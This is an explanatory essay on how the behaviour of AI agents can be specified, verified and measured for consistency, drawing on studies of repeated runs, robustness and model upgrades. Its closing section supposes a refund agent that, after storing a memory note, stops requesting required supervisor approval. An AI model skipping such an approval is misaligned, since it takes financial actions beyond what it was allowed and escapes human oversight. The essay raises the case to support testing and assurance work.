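# Which Behaviours of AI Agents Can Be Specified, Bounded or Guaranteed

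## What has to be known about a behaviour before it can be verified?

In software engineering, verification means checking whether a program meets a written statement of what it should do. The methods range from running a few tests to proving a theorem about every possible input. An AI agent is harder to check than most programs. It consists of a language model and the software that lets the model call tools, keep memory and act over many steps. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) points out that such a system has no single body of source code, and that its behaviour depends on prompts, tools, memories, policies and plans, some of which the agent can rewrite while it runs.

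People who rely on an agent, or who are liable when it fails, want some assurance before they use it. No method can provide that assurance until someone has chosen a behaviour and defined it precisely enough that any given run either has it or lacks it. Few of the behaviours people want from an agent are defined that precisely at first.

### One agent and four candidate properties

Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. It has four tools: `find_order` looks up an order, `request_approval` asks a human supervisor to approve a payment, `refund(order, amount)` pays money back, and `send_message` writes to the customer. A customer complains that a kettle arrived broken, and the agent does the following:

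```
1  find_order(4471)               result: delivered, 140 dollars paid
2  request_approval(4471, 140)    result: granted
3  refund(4471, 140)              result: paid
4  send_message("We have refunded your 140 dollars.")
```

This is a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions, their arguments and the resulting events in one run. A second run on the same complaint might look up the order twice, or write to the customer before doing anything else. A property is a statement that is true or false of a trace or, in some cases, of a set of traces. The shop's owner might propose four:

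- the approval rule: the agent makes no refund above 100 dollars without prior approval;
- the same-order property: the agent calls the same tools in the same order each time;
- the resolution property: the customer's problem is solved;
- the honesty property: the agent never misleads.

The approval rule translates almost word for word into logic. For every event *i* in the trace that is a refund of more than 100 dollars on some order, there must be an earlier event *j* < *i* that grants approval for that order. A short program can check the log against this rule. Barke and Murali list several example specifications of the same form, such as a rule that an agent must authenticate a customer before it retrieves that customer's order. They assign these to linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

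The same-order property is just as easy to decide, though only by comparing two or more runs. The shop probably shouldn't want it, since an agent that apologises before it looks up the order has done no harm. Barke and Murali argue that determinism is the wrong goal, because operating systems have long offered predictable interfaces on top of unpredictable thread schedulers by limiting what the scheduler may do.

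The resolution property is hard to verify for a different reason. The trace stops at the message, but whether the customer's problem is over depends on later events that may go unrecorded. Verifying the honesty property requires comparing what the agent wrote with what it had judged to be true. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) explains that neither the outcome of the task nor the final report is enough to establish that judgement.

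### The right specification, and who decides

A specification is a precise statement of the properties a system must have and the conditions under which they must hold. Even the approval rule is not yet a good specification, because it allows two 70-dollar refunds on the same order without approval and allows the agent to use one approval for two separate refunds. A shop could correctly prove that its agent follows this rule and still lose money.

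*Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) draws the standard distinction between verification, which checks whether the software meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification meets the user's requirements. A successful proof shows only that the software meets its specification. If the specification departs from what the developer meant, verification may succeed "only for the wrong property" (*Dissect-and-Restore*, 2025). In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study of people who prove programs correct for a living, one participant said that after a positive result "you have to know that your specification is good".

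Testing requires less preparation than proof, but it still needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour was correct. An oracle can be a rule, a reference answer, a person or a model. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle *D* as a partial function from a sequence of inputs and observed responses to true or false, where "partial" means that *D* returns no verdict for some sequences. The paper compares *D* with a ground truth *G* that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (*G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)). In general, no oracle is both. The paper also allows for probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1, and notes that a human is the last resort when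 every automatic oracle falls short.

Suppose the shop tries the rule "the trace contains a refund" as an oracle for the resolution property. The rule is unsound because it accepts runs in which the customer wanted a new kettle but got a refund, and incomplete because it rejects runs in which the agent explained how to seat the lid and the kettle then worked. Patching the rule case by case will not help much. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one query has many acceptable answers, and what is acceptable depends on the context and the person asking.

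Language models have made oracles easier to obtain. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) notes in a review of the literature that a model can now write the oracle for a program or act as the oracle itself. Someone then has to check the oracle, and the evidence it receives matters too, because an oracle that reads the agent's own summary of a conversation is judging the summary rather than the conversation. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) requires that the evidence correspond to the run under assessment, and raises the question of whether a reported trace is authentic.

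### What a proof needs before it starts

A proof needs a predicate, a model of the system, and assumptions that stay true after deployment. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, writes the verification question as whether *M* ⊨ φ, meaning that the system model *M* satisfies the formula φ. People have to supply both *M* and φ to the proof tool. In a study of an automated air traffic control system, people spent over 100 hours preparing these inputs, and the computer then checked them in less than 10 hours. A follow-on study covered a large space of possible designs. Preparation took more than 1,000 person-hours and produced 1,620 pairs of a model and a set of specifications, and the computer checked each pair in about five minutes on average. Rozier concluded that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in the verification of autonomous systems. The engineers of these systems wanted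 them analysed, and there is little reason to expect that preparing the inputs would take less work for a language-model agent.

Assumptions cause less visible trouble. Winikoff's paper predates language-model agents by more than a decade, and its agents are programs made of explicit rules. The example is a robot that collects rubbish on a grid and carries it to bins. Winikoff proves that the robot finishes the job by defining a number, which is the total rubbish listed on the robot's internal map plus half of what the robot is carrying. An unexplored location counts as one more than the largest possible amount. Picking up rubbish lowers the number because each unit counts in full on the grid but only half on the robot. Dropping rubbish in a bin and exploring an unknown location also lower it. Moving leaves it unchanged, but the robot never makes two moves in a row. The number must therefore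 reach zero, and then the grid is clean.

The proof is wrong, or at least incomplete, because it assumes without stating it that bins exist and that the robot's map matches the actual grid. If the map lists a dirty location as clean, the robot stops with rubbish still on the floor. If the map lists rubbish where there is none, the robot tries to pick it up for ever. A hundred random tests exposed two kinds of failure that the proof had missed, and a thousand, which ran in under half a second, exposed four. An assumption can also stop being true. Winikoff gives the example of binary search, a textbook algorithm that computer scientists had proved correct and programmers had used for a generation. It failed once arrays grew so large that the sum of two positions exceeded the largest integer the machine could represent.

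The robot also shows how hard it is to write φ. "The robot eventually cleans the grid" demands too much, because a blocked path may make success impossible. Winikoff therefore tries "succeeds where possible":

(*I* ∧ ∃*A* ∈ *A*\*. [*A*]*G*) ⇒ [*P*]*G*

Under this formula, if the initial assumptions *I* hold and some sequence of available actions *A* would achieve the goal *G*, then the robot's program *P* must achieve it. This is better but still requires too much. If a prize is behind one of two closed doors and the robot can open only one, a winning action exists, so the formula requires the robot to win even though it has no information about which door to choose. The resolution property has the same problem. If a customer leaves out half the story, some reply might solve their problem, but the agent has no way to know which one.

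### The question since language models

For rule-based agents, the model *M* could at least be obtained. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes agents written in GWENDOLEN, a language whose programs spell out beliefs and intentions, so a model checker can exhaustively examine the code that the agent will run. A language-model agent's decisions don't come from such code. Barke and Murali name three assumptions of classical program analysis that fail for it. The object under analysis may not stay fixed, since the agent can revise its own memory, plans and instructions. The basic predicates may have no fixed meaning, since a fallible model may decide whether, say, food is rotten. And one run can yield several different event logs. In the shop, suppose the agent sends a refund just after the supervisor clicks "approve" but before the answer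 comes back. The log satisfies the approval rule if it dates the approval by the click, but violates the rule if it dates the approval by the answer.

In September 2025, researchers in software engineering and formal methods met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss where specifications come from. The report, *Specification Engineering* by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, records that they could not agree on what a specification is. Some meant a document that describes expected behaviour, while others counted nearly every software artefact, including code. They instead discussed properties of specifications, such as formality, readability and purpose. A working group on AI listed what should count as a bug in an AI system among its open problems. Taylor Johnson proposed that the field try to verify a model like ChatGPT, and included the question of what one would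 verify in the proposal's title.

Ekaterina Komendantskaya's talk at the seminar offered a partial answer. She described the "missing spec" problem, in which engineers fit a machine-learning component to data and get no specification with it. Often, though, the system around the component provides one. The designers of a car know how close it can safely get to an obstacle, whatever its neural network has learned. Similarly, the 100-dollar limit in the approval rule comes from the shop's accounts, not from the language model.

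"Specification discovery" would be a fair name for the search for behaviours that can be stated and checked, but the term is not yet standard. Software testers call the difficulty of this search the test oracle problem. In formal methods it is called the specification bottleneck, which *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes as the labour of turning design intent into precise properties, environmental assumptions and models. The Dagstuhl group's term, specification engineering, covers maintaining specifications as well as writing them. *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that, in practice, verification tools "remain idle" until someone supplies a specification.

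But a specification doesn't have to cover everything. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a formal-methods company, compares a specification to a map of a territory. The compiler for the Rust programming language guarantees that a safe program makes no memory errors and leaves open what else the program does. For agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise suggests stating the goal in ordinary language and attaching a formal prohibition, such as never deleting files outside the working directory. The shop could give the agent the resolution property as an instruction and hold it to the approval rule as a specification.

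### From a property to a claim that people can rely on

Verifying a property of an agent is only part of the case for using it. Winikoff cites an analysis of roughly 1,100 accidental deaths caused by computer failures up to 1992. Software bugs accounted for no more than 3 percent of them, and faulty interaction between people and computers for over 90 percent. The data are old and don't concern agents, but they give a reason to look beyond the code. Winikoff recommends doing this with an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that links the evidence to the claims. The best-known form is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

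For the shop, the claim might be that no customer receives more than 100 dollars without a supervisor's consent. The evidence might be a proof about the software that handles refunds, plus the payment records. The argument would have to explain why a logged approval means that a supervisor looked at the request. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) calls for a bounded scope, explicit assumptions and evidence that others can inspect. It also requires somebody to maintain all of these as the system changes, which matters for agents because they are so changeable.

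Work on any one property has three steps. The first is to find a candidate behaviour and state it. The second is to test whether it is inspectable, meaning that recorded evidence can settle whether it holds, and stable, meaning that its frequency stays within stated limits over repeated runs and a stated range of conditions. The third is to decide whether to attempt a proof, settle for a limit on how often the property fails, or claim neither. If software outside the model can enforce the property, the model's own behaviour can be less stable.

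Stable behaviour need not produce the same outcome every time. In about 95 of every 100 series of 1,000 fair coin tosses, the number of heads will lie between 469 and 531, even though no single toss is predictable. If someone then secretly swaps the coin for one that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the next 1,000 tosses will give around 700 heads. The swap could not have been predicted from the earlier tosses, and even a million of them would only have given a more precise estimate of the old coin's odds.

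The scatter from toss to toss corresponds to variability, the differences between runs of the same agent under the same conditions. The swap corresponds to drift, a change in the distribution the runs come from. In the shop, drift may begin when the provider updates the language model, when the owner rewrites the returns policy, or when the weeks after a holiday bring different complaints. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping a contract of what should have happened separate from the trace of what did happen, so that the team can check each change against the same contract.

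If the refund software itself refuses any unapproved payment above 100 dollars, the approval rule can hold on every run, however much the runs vary, and it can keep holding under a new model as long as nobody alters that software. For the resolution property, the shop has only its record of past runs. How far it can trust that record depends on how much the runs vary and whether the model has changed since.

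## How much does an agent vary when nothing around it changes?

The simplest way to test an agent's stability is to give it the same task again. The shop's owner could replay the kettle complaint ten times, with the same model, instructions and tools, and compare the ten traces. Several research groups have done this on a much larger scale and found that repeated runs differ a good deal, though much more in some respects than in others.

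### Where the differences come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score. Even at temperature 0, the output often varies between runs because the scores themselves shift slightly.

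The cause is rounding. Computers store fractions with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's scores come from very long sums. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

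In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order changes mainly because the load on the server varies (quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, 2025). It said a common explanation, that parallel processor cores add their shares in whatever order they finish, was mostly wrong. A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on the traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits its long sums into blocks, and so the order of addition. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when the traffic changes. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations responsible, including matrix multiplication and attention, to split their sums the same way at every batch size. SGLang, a program for running language models,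 builds on that work. A shop that rents its model from a provider can't make this change itself.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents still vary at temperature 0. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, where the agent's fix is judged by the project's own tests. They paired each of three models with two scaffolds (the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools). They ran each pair on the full set ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend, for a total of 60,000 runs.

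In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4 and 26.4 percent of the tasks across runs at its recommended temperature of 0.6. At temperature 0, the range was slightly wider, from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model with extra training for coding, ran in the other scaffold. At temperature 0, its average fell by about a third, from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, while the standard deviation between runs stayed at 1.0 percentage points. These results don't establish that rounding alone causes the remaining variability, since tools may also respond differently or at different speeds.

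### How small disagreements add up

Suppose two runs of an agent that have agreed on every decision so far agree on the next one with probability 0.98. The chance that they agree on all of *n* decisions is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 82 percent for 10 decisions, 50 percent for 34, and 13 percent for 100.

An agreement rate of 0.98 is already high. If an agent choosing between two options takes its usual one 99 times in 100, two runs will both take it about 98% of the time (0.99² ≈ 0.98), and they will almost never both take the other. For two runs to agree on every one of 100 decisions even half the time, the rate would have to be 0.993. The coding runs of Bjarnason and colleagues averaged about 31 tool calls, and the model writes many tokens for each call.

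This calculation applies only until the runs first disagree, because after that they no longer have the same input. If one run of the shop's agent looks up the order and another asks the customer for a photo, the customer's reply becomes part of the second run, and the two runs make every later decision from different conversations. They may still end with the same refund, but that isn't guaranteed.

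If the risk of disagreement were a steady 2 percent per decision, runs would first disagree at the 50th decision on average. Real agents tend to diverge sooner. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow different strategies. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta tested agents built on four models, for a total of 8,000 runs, on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from more than one article. With the Llama model, runs first diverged at the second step on 50.5 percent of the questions. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model.

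### Does the agent succeed every time?

Different routes may not matter if they lead to the same result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes twelve metrics for agents. Four concern consistency, and the rest cover robustness to changed prompts and tools, the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, and safety. To measure outcome consistency, the experimenter runs each of *T* tasks several times and records *p*ₜ, the share of runs that succeed on task *t*. The score is

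*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it. It scores 0.36 if the agent solves it in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if the agent solves it in three out of five.

With few runs, this measure overstates an agent's consistency. An agent that solves a task exactly half the time has a true score of 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2. With *K* runs per task, the expected score is *C* + (1 − *C*)/*K*, where *C* is the true value, because chance scatter pushes the observed shares away from one half. Computing (*KĈ* − 1)/(*K* − 1) from the observed score *Ĉ* corrects for this. Without the correction, an agent tested three times per task will look steadier, on average, than the same agent tested ten times.

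Another common measure, pass^k, is the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. Its optimistic counterpart, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of them does. If an agent solved a task in *c* of *m* recorded runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successes divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

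For 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22 percent. Pass@5 is 100 percent, since any five of the ten runs must include a success. A shop that lets customers try again until they are happy might care about pass@k, but one that has to treat every customer alike needs pass^k.

Bjarnason and colleagues report how many tasks an agent solved at least once in five attempts and how many it solved every time. DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold used to train it, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time. It therefore solved 37 percent of tasks in some attempts but not others. Devstral 2, a larger and stronger model, solved 63.5 percent on an average attempt, 76.2 percent at least once and 49.1 percent every time, so it solved 27 percent only some of the time.

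These figures also show that variability differs between tasks. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4 percent chance on every task, it would solve a given task five times running only 0.5 percent of the time. The actual figure is about thirty times higher. The agent solves some tasks dependably, fails others dependably, and is erratic on the rest. An overall success rate hides this pattern, and it also hides most of the run-to-run variability because lucky and unlucky results on 500 tasks largely cancel out. The overall rate still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs, depending on the agent. Published comparisons often use a single run and rely on differences of two or three points. By resampling recorded runs, Mehta estimated that single-run evaluations put models in the wrong order 29.3 percent of the time.

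### Steady tools and varying arguments

The same-order property, which requires the shop's agent to call the same tools in the same order each time, either holds for a pair of runs or doesn't. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) used tool-sequence similarity to measure how closely two runs match. This measure counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tool names into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. If a second run looks up the order twice but otherwise matches the shop's original run of four calls, one insertion separates them and the longer run has five calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

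Yagubyan measured argument consistency separately. At each step, the score is the number of name-and-value pairs that the two calls share, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both. For example, `refund(4471, 140)` and `refund(4471, 120)` share the order number but not the amount, so they have one pair in common out of three and score 0.33.

The experiment ran 19 office tasks ten times on each of six models at temperature 1, producing 1,140 traces. The tasks included finding a contact's email address and sending a message, and calculating the value of a warehouse's stock. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The final messages to the user matched word for word in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons, even when the tool calls were identical. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72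 for clearly stated tasks. Differences between the models' argument scores were not statistically significant, so making a request clearer may improve consistency more than changing the model.

Yagubyan concludes that agents learn stable procedures but vary in the arguments they fill in. That is plausible, but the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 exaggerates the difference. Argument consistency compares calls by position, second with second and third with third, and counts the arguments as wholly different when the tools differ. In the shop example, one extra look-up shifts every later call by one position. Tool-sequence similarity is still 0.8, but argument consistency falls to 0.25, even if every value in the two runs is the same. Yagubyan lists this mixing of the two kinds of variation among the study's limitations.

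The tasks were also short, with hard ones averaging only three tool calls, and the simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request. Yagubyan reports that 60 percent of divergences began in the first two steps, but runs this short leave little room for them to begin later. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used essentially the same edit-distance measure on longer tasks, and found that agents repeat the same mix of actions more reliably than the same order. One of its benchmarks is GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and file handling. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, part of a public dashboard for the study's results, similarity across 15 agents ranges from 0.53 to 0.79 for the order of actions and from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions regardless of order. Yagubyan's figure for tool order, 0.87, is probably higher because the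 runs had so few steps.

Yagubyan also found that groups of runs with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2 percent of the time, against 61.2 percent for the rest, while argument consistency was not significantly related to correctness. The scoring explains part of this pattern. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so erratic tool choices inevitably lowered scores. Arguments were checked only against expected patterns, so most differences in wording did not affect the score.

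Varying the amount of a refund is harmful, unlike varying the wording of a search query. On τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle an airline's customer requests, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules. The shop's approval rule depends on both the order of two tool calls and an argument, the refund amount, because only refunds above 100 dollars need approval. An owner who tested only whether the agent calls its tools in the same order each time would miss the part of the rule that depends on the amount.

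### Consistent and wrong

On HotpotQA, agreement between repeated runs of an agent is some evidence that its answer is right. Mehta found that agents were right 82 to 87 percent of the time on questions where ten runs took at most two different paths, and 41 to 65 percent of the time where they took four or more. The difference persisted after controls for question difficulty. An agent that answers only when three runs agree answers 54 to 62 percent of the questions and gets 87 to 88 percent of those right, a gain of 6 to 14 percentage points over a single run.

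That still leaves 12 or 13 wrong answers in every 100 on which three runs agreed. If the runs made mistakes independently, and each was right three times in four on every question, fewer than 4 in 100 would be wrong, even if all the wrong runs gave the same answer. The runs must therefore share some of their mistakes, and more repetition won't remove those.

Shared mistakes are much more common in coding. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with five runs per task. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run, and 44 percent of its fixes passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five fixes failed. Those tasks account for 95 of its 140 failed runs, or 68 percent. Mehta calls such cases silent semantic failures, because nothing crashes and the run looks complete. Such failures made up 80 percent of failed runs for Llama 4 Maverick, 40 percent for Claude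 4.5 Sonnet and 16 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's figure is lower partly because it tended to submit nothing when it got stuck. On most tasks, each model solved the problem in either all five runs or none.

Mehta argues that the agent misreads the bug report in the same way each time and rebuilds the same wrong fix. Mehta's evidence is that failed fixes for one task resemble each other far more than fixes for different tasks do. For GPT-5 the textual similarity was 0.27, against 0.01 for unrelated tasks. But any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same part of the same file, so they would probably resemble each other more than fixes for unrelated tasks even if the agent made a different mistake each time. Across all 50 tasks, solved or not, GPT-5's fixes for the same task had an average similarity of 0.29. If both figures use the same measure, its repeated failures were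 no more alike than its fixes for the same task generally were. Some of the silent failures could therefore be five different wrong fixes.

Other results favour Mehta's explanation. Every model failed eight of the tasks on every run, and seven were silent failures for at least three of the four models, which suggests that the obvious reading of their bug reports is wrong. Telling the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing any code barely changed the success rate, which went from 44.4 to 46.0 percent for GPT-5 and from 65.2 to 64.8 percent for Claude. Presumably, an agent that has misread a report states its misreading and then acts on it.

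Whichever explanation is right, someone who checks only whether runs agree, or whether they finish, will notice nothing wrong. A claim that an agent "is consistent" also needs to say which property stays the same. Mehta compared runs by their number of steps, the commands the agent issued and the text of the resulting fix. Across 200 combinations of model and task, variation in step count had almost no correlation with variation in the other two. Claude had the steadiest step count and solved the most tasks, but its fixes were among the least similar.

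### Noise and fixed error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate an agent's errors into a part that repeats and a part that varies. They borrow the standard statistical identity

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average behaviour and the correct answer. Variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every run makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if individual runs stray but their average is right.

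For code, they record which of a project's unit tests each run passes. If the agent's code passes a given test with probability *p*, the expected error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance's share of the error is *p*. If 8 runs in 10 pass the test, the error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance, for a share of 80 percent. If no run passes, the error is 1 and the share is 0. For multiple-choice questions, they use an equivalent split based on the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers.

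Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question in most of their tests, which included science questions, SWE-bench and a set of safety questions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, the variance share was higher on questions where the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so they also split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer half again had the higher variance share, although its accuracy was about the same. This doesn't establish that long reasoning raises the variance share, because a run may be long because the model has already gone wrong.

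The effect of model size was less clear. In larger Qwen3 models, the share of error due to variance was lower on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose noisily. Larger models made fewer errors overall, so a model can become more reliable even while a growing fraction of its remaining errors are erratic.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that the failures of very capable AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data support a narrower claim, because they measured whether outcomes vary, and an agent with a fixed goal can produce varied outcomes. If the shop's agent always tried to end conversations as fast as possible, it might refund one customer, refuse another and send a third to a help page. This could count as incoherence on their measure, even though the agent had the same goal each time.

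Their emphasis on variation between runs seems to conflict with Mehta's finding that most of GPT-5's coding failures repeat on every run. Run length may explain some of the difference. Mehta found a weak but statistically significant negative correlation (−0.26) between run length and silent failures. GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps per task, while Gemini, which had the fewest silent failures, averaged 78.5. In a short run, an agent has little opportunity to correct an early misreading, and the misreading has little opportunity to turn into something else. This explanation is tentative because the four models differ in many other ways.

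The division matters when improving an agent because the remedies differ. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers reduces the variance share, as expected, because averaging cancels scatter. Combining answers doesn't correct a mistake they all share. It is also of limited use for actions that can't be undone. The shop can compare ten draft replies before it sends one, but it can't issue a refund ten times to compare the results.

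### Do newer models vary less?

Most of these measurements come from models that their developers have since replaced.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B | 19 simulated office tasks | 10 |
| Hägele and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3 | multiple-choice, coding and safety questions | usually 30 or more |
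| Bjarnason and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview, Devstral 2 | 500 coding tasks | 10 per setting |
| Mehta, on coding | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick | 50 coding tasks | 5 |
| *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* | 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26 airline tasks, 165 research questions | 5 |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers the widest range of model release dates, from March 2024 to May 2026. It used temperature 0 for all models except the reasoning models, whose providers didn't allow it. It found that accuracy had improved much faster than consistency, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their choice of approach varies more.

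On GAIA, outcome consistency ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 across the 15 agents on the dashboard. The most accurate agent, which answers 79.2 percent of the questions correctly, and the least accurate, at 12.9 percent, both score 0.84. A very weak agent is bound to be somewhat consistent because it fails most of the time. Even if its successes were spread as evenly as possible over the questions, an accuracy of 12.9 percent would give an outcome consistency of about 0.55.

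On the dashboard, Princeton HAL's pages for individual models give results for the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.761 for a small model from 2024. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3 percent and 0.795 for a model from December 2025, and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5 percent and 0.829 for a model released in April 2026. The similarity of action order rose more than outcome consistency, from 0.613 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.754 for GPT-5.2 and 0.815 for GPT-5.5.

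The outcome scores are based on very few runs, apparently three per task rather than the five the paper describes. Five runs on each of the 26 tasks would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives 79.5 percent, one of the three reported accuracies. Three runs would make 78 attempts, and 62 successes in 78 is 79.5 percent. The other two accuracies also fit three runs. With three runs, a task scores 1 if the results agree and 1/9 if they don't. The published scores therefore imply that Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on 7 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 6 and GPT-5.5 on 5. Correcting for the small number of runs lowers the three scores to about 0.64, 0.69 and 0.74. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell by one.

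## How long does a measured behaviour last when the model, the task or the surroundings change?

The experiments so far repeated each task under the same conditions, but a shop's conditions change. Customers describe broken kettles in new ways, the payment company renames a field, and the provider replaces the model. A success rate the owner measured in March may no longer hold in June.

### Reworded requests, renamed fields and failing tools

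*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures robustness by running the same tasks under normal and altered conditions and comparing the accuracy:

*R* = min(accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent that solves 60 percent of tasks normally and 54 percent after the change scores 0.9 (54 divided by 60). The paper applies this formula to three kinds of change. For prompt robustness, a language model rewrites each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For environment robustness, the data and tools change form but keep their meaning, so that `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber` and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM. For fault robustness, each tool call has a 20 percent chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.

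Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and to environment changes, but their robustness to changes in the prompt varied much more. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the request was reworded, but on GAIA's research questions several lost a lot. The paper suggests that an airline request permits only a few valid sequences of tool calls, however the customer phrases it. On a research question, it suggests, an agent that reads the wording slightly differently may start a different web search and never recover.

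The high fault scores are weaker evidence than they look. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around each tool makes up to three recovery attempts before the agent receives an error, and these succeed with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three fail only 10.5 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a 20 percent fault rate means that about 2 percent of calls return an error to the agent. The paper also acknowledges that its environment changes leave out harder cases, such as a database migration or a new version of a tool's interface. Some of the rewording may make a task easier. For example, one sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its paraphrases names Paris.

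The formula also compares only averages. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the score is still 1. The formula counts only completed tasks, but a run can end with the right refund and still break the shop's approval rule, so the owner would need to count breaches separately under each kind of change.

### A new model version

An upgrade can improve one behaviour and worsen another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* had agents state their confidence after each GAIA task and compared it with how often they were right. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, stood out because its stated confidence closely matched its success rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released less than five months later, was the only model that consistently understated its chances of being right.

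Suppose a company sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever the agent's stated confidence is below 80 percent. If the company chose that threshold for an older model, a newer model that states lower confidence would send reviewers too many answers, even if its answers were just as good. Comparing accuracy before and after the upgrade would not reveal the problem, so the company would have to repeat every measurement it relies on.

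### Why memory breaks version control

Engineers usually use version control to track changes to the model, prompts, tools and code, and test again when any of them changes. This works only if the agent can't change in any other way.

An agent with lasting memory can change its behaviour even when its model, prompts, tools and code stay the same. Suppose a supervisor approves three kettle refunds in a row, and the shop's agent stores the note "kettle refunds are always approved". The software adds this note to the model's input for every later kettle complaint, and the agent begins to skip the approval request, because the model's output depends on its whole input. The version record shows no change, so nobody repeats the tests.

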